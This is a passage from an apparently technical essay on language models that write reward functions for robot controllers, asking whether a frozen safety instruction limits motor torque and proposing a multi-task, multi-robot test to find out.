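The best recent comparison, by Atasever and colleagues, suggests that whether a stronger language model needs less task-specific help depends on the task, even on the same robot. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 swapped rankings at high speed once the prompt prescribed a gait. The researchers conclude that a generated rule set can't be judged apart from the setting in which the robot uses it.

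Newer systems also give the model more of the work. According to *Embodied First Exam* (2026), *HARBOR* (2026) uses a team of agents to set up the simulation, design the reward and tune the training. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes ELEVATE, which works with a four-legged robot with an arm. When the robot's program keeps failing because it lacks a skill, a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, writes the reward, training curriculum and success criteria for a new controller. It starts from templates supplied by the framework, which would be a natural place for a fixed set of motor penalties.

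In some of these systems, people still supply safety limits for particular tasks. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents improve policies directly on real robots, and each environment has its own safety constraints. Agents write the environment's code and refine it after a person assesses it. The person does this once per task, and every later candidate on every robot benefits. This reuse is more limited than an instruction that works everywhere, but it may be more realistic.

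A short literature search found no hardware result from 2025 or 2026 in which a newer language model wrote the reward and the researchers reported motor torque or temperature, though such results may exist. Researchers could measure motor load on robots trained with machine-written rewards, since others have published such measurements for the Unitree Go2, whose software provides torque estimates. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) reports the mean torque, the rate at which torque changed and the energy used over 10,000 control steps on the real robot. Across the configurations it compares, mean torque ranged from 3.8 to 4.6 N·m and energy from about 14,600 to 20,700 joules. *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) reports the current and torque of a Go2 while standing and while walking 12 feet, along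 with the same figures for the manufacturer's controller.

### A test on unseen tasks

To find out whether a fix is general, its author would have to write it once, freeze it, and let other people apply it to tasks and robots that the author had not seen. Four versions of each task would separate the possible sources of protection:

- no safety instruction
- the frozen instruction
- an instruction that an engineer writes for that task, as in DrEureka
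- no instruction, but a frozen set of penalties and limits scaled to each robot's motors

The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. A set made up of balancing tasks would make every version look good, because a jerky robot falls and the search discards its reward. The test should include sprints, jumps and heavy pushes, where overdriving the motors improves the score. It should also include a task such as crawling, where a rule about body height or ground contact would be wrong.

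The tasks would also have to be new to the language model. Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4 had not already seen the published settings for their tasks, since it chose very poor randomization ranges when the prompt gave it none. That check doesn't cover rewards, and DrEureka's prompts and final rewards have been public since 2024. A newer model that writes a good reward for a Go1 on a yoga ball may be reproducing one from its training data.

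The researchers would log motor load on each robot as in the Go1 experiment proposed in the previous section, but would record each joint's torque as a share of its limit so that different robots can be compared. Six tasks spread over three robots, with four versions per task and three independent searches per version, make 72 searches. At AnyBipe's rate of eight hours a search, the simulation would take 24 days. Testing on the robots would probably take longer.

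If the frozen instruction kept motor load about as low as the task-specific ones did, engineers could reuse DrEureka's approach with little extra work. If it helped on the balancing tasks but failed on the sprints, DrEureka's protection came mostly from the person who wrote the task details. The frozen penalties might produce the coolest motors but the worst task scores, which would support Ma and colleagues' warning about adding penalties from outside.

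The researchers should report the worst joint on each task as well as the average across tasks. An instruction that works on five tasks but burns out a knee on the sixth would still look good on average.
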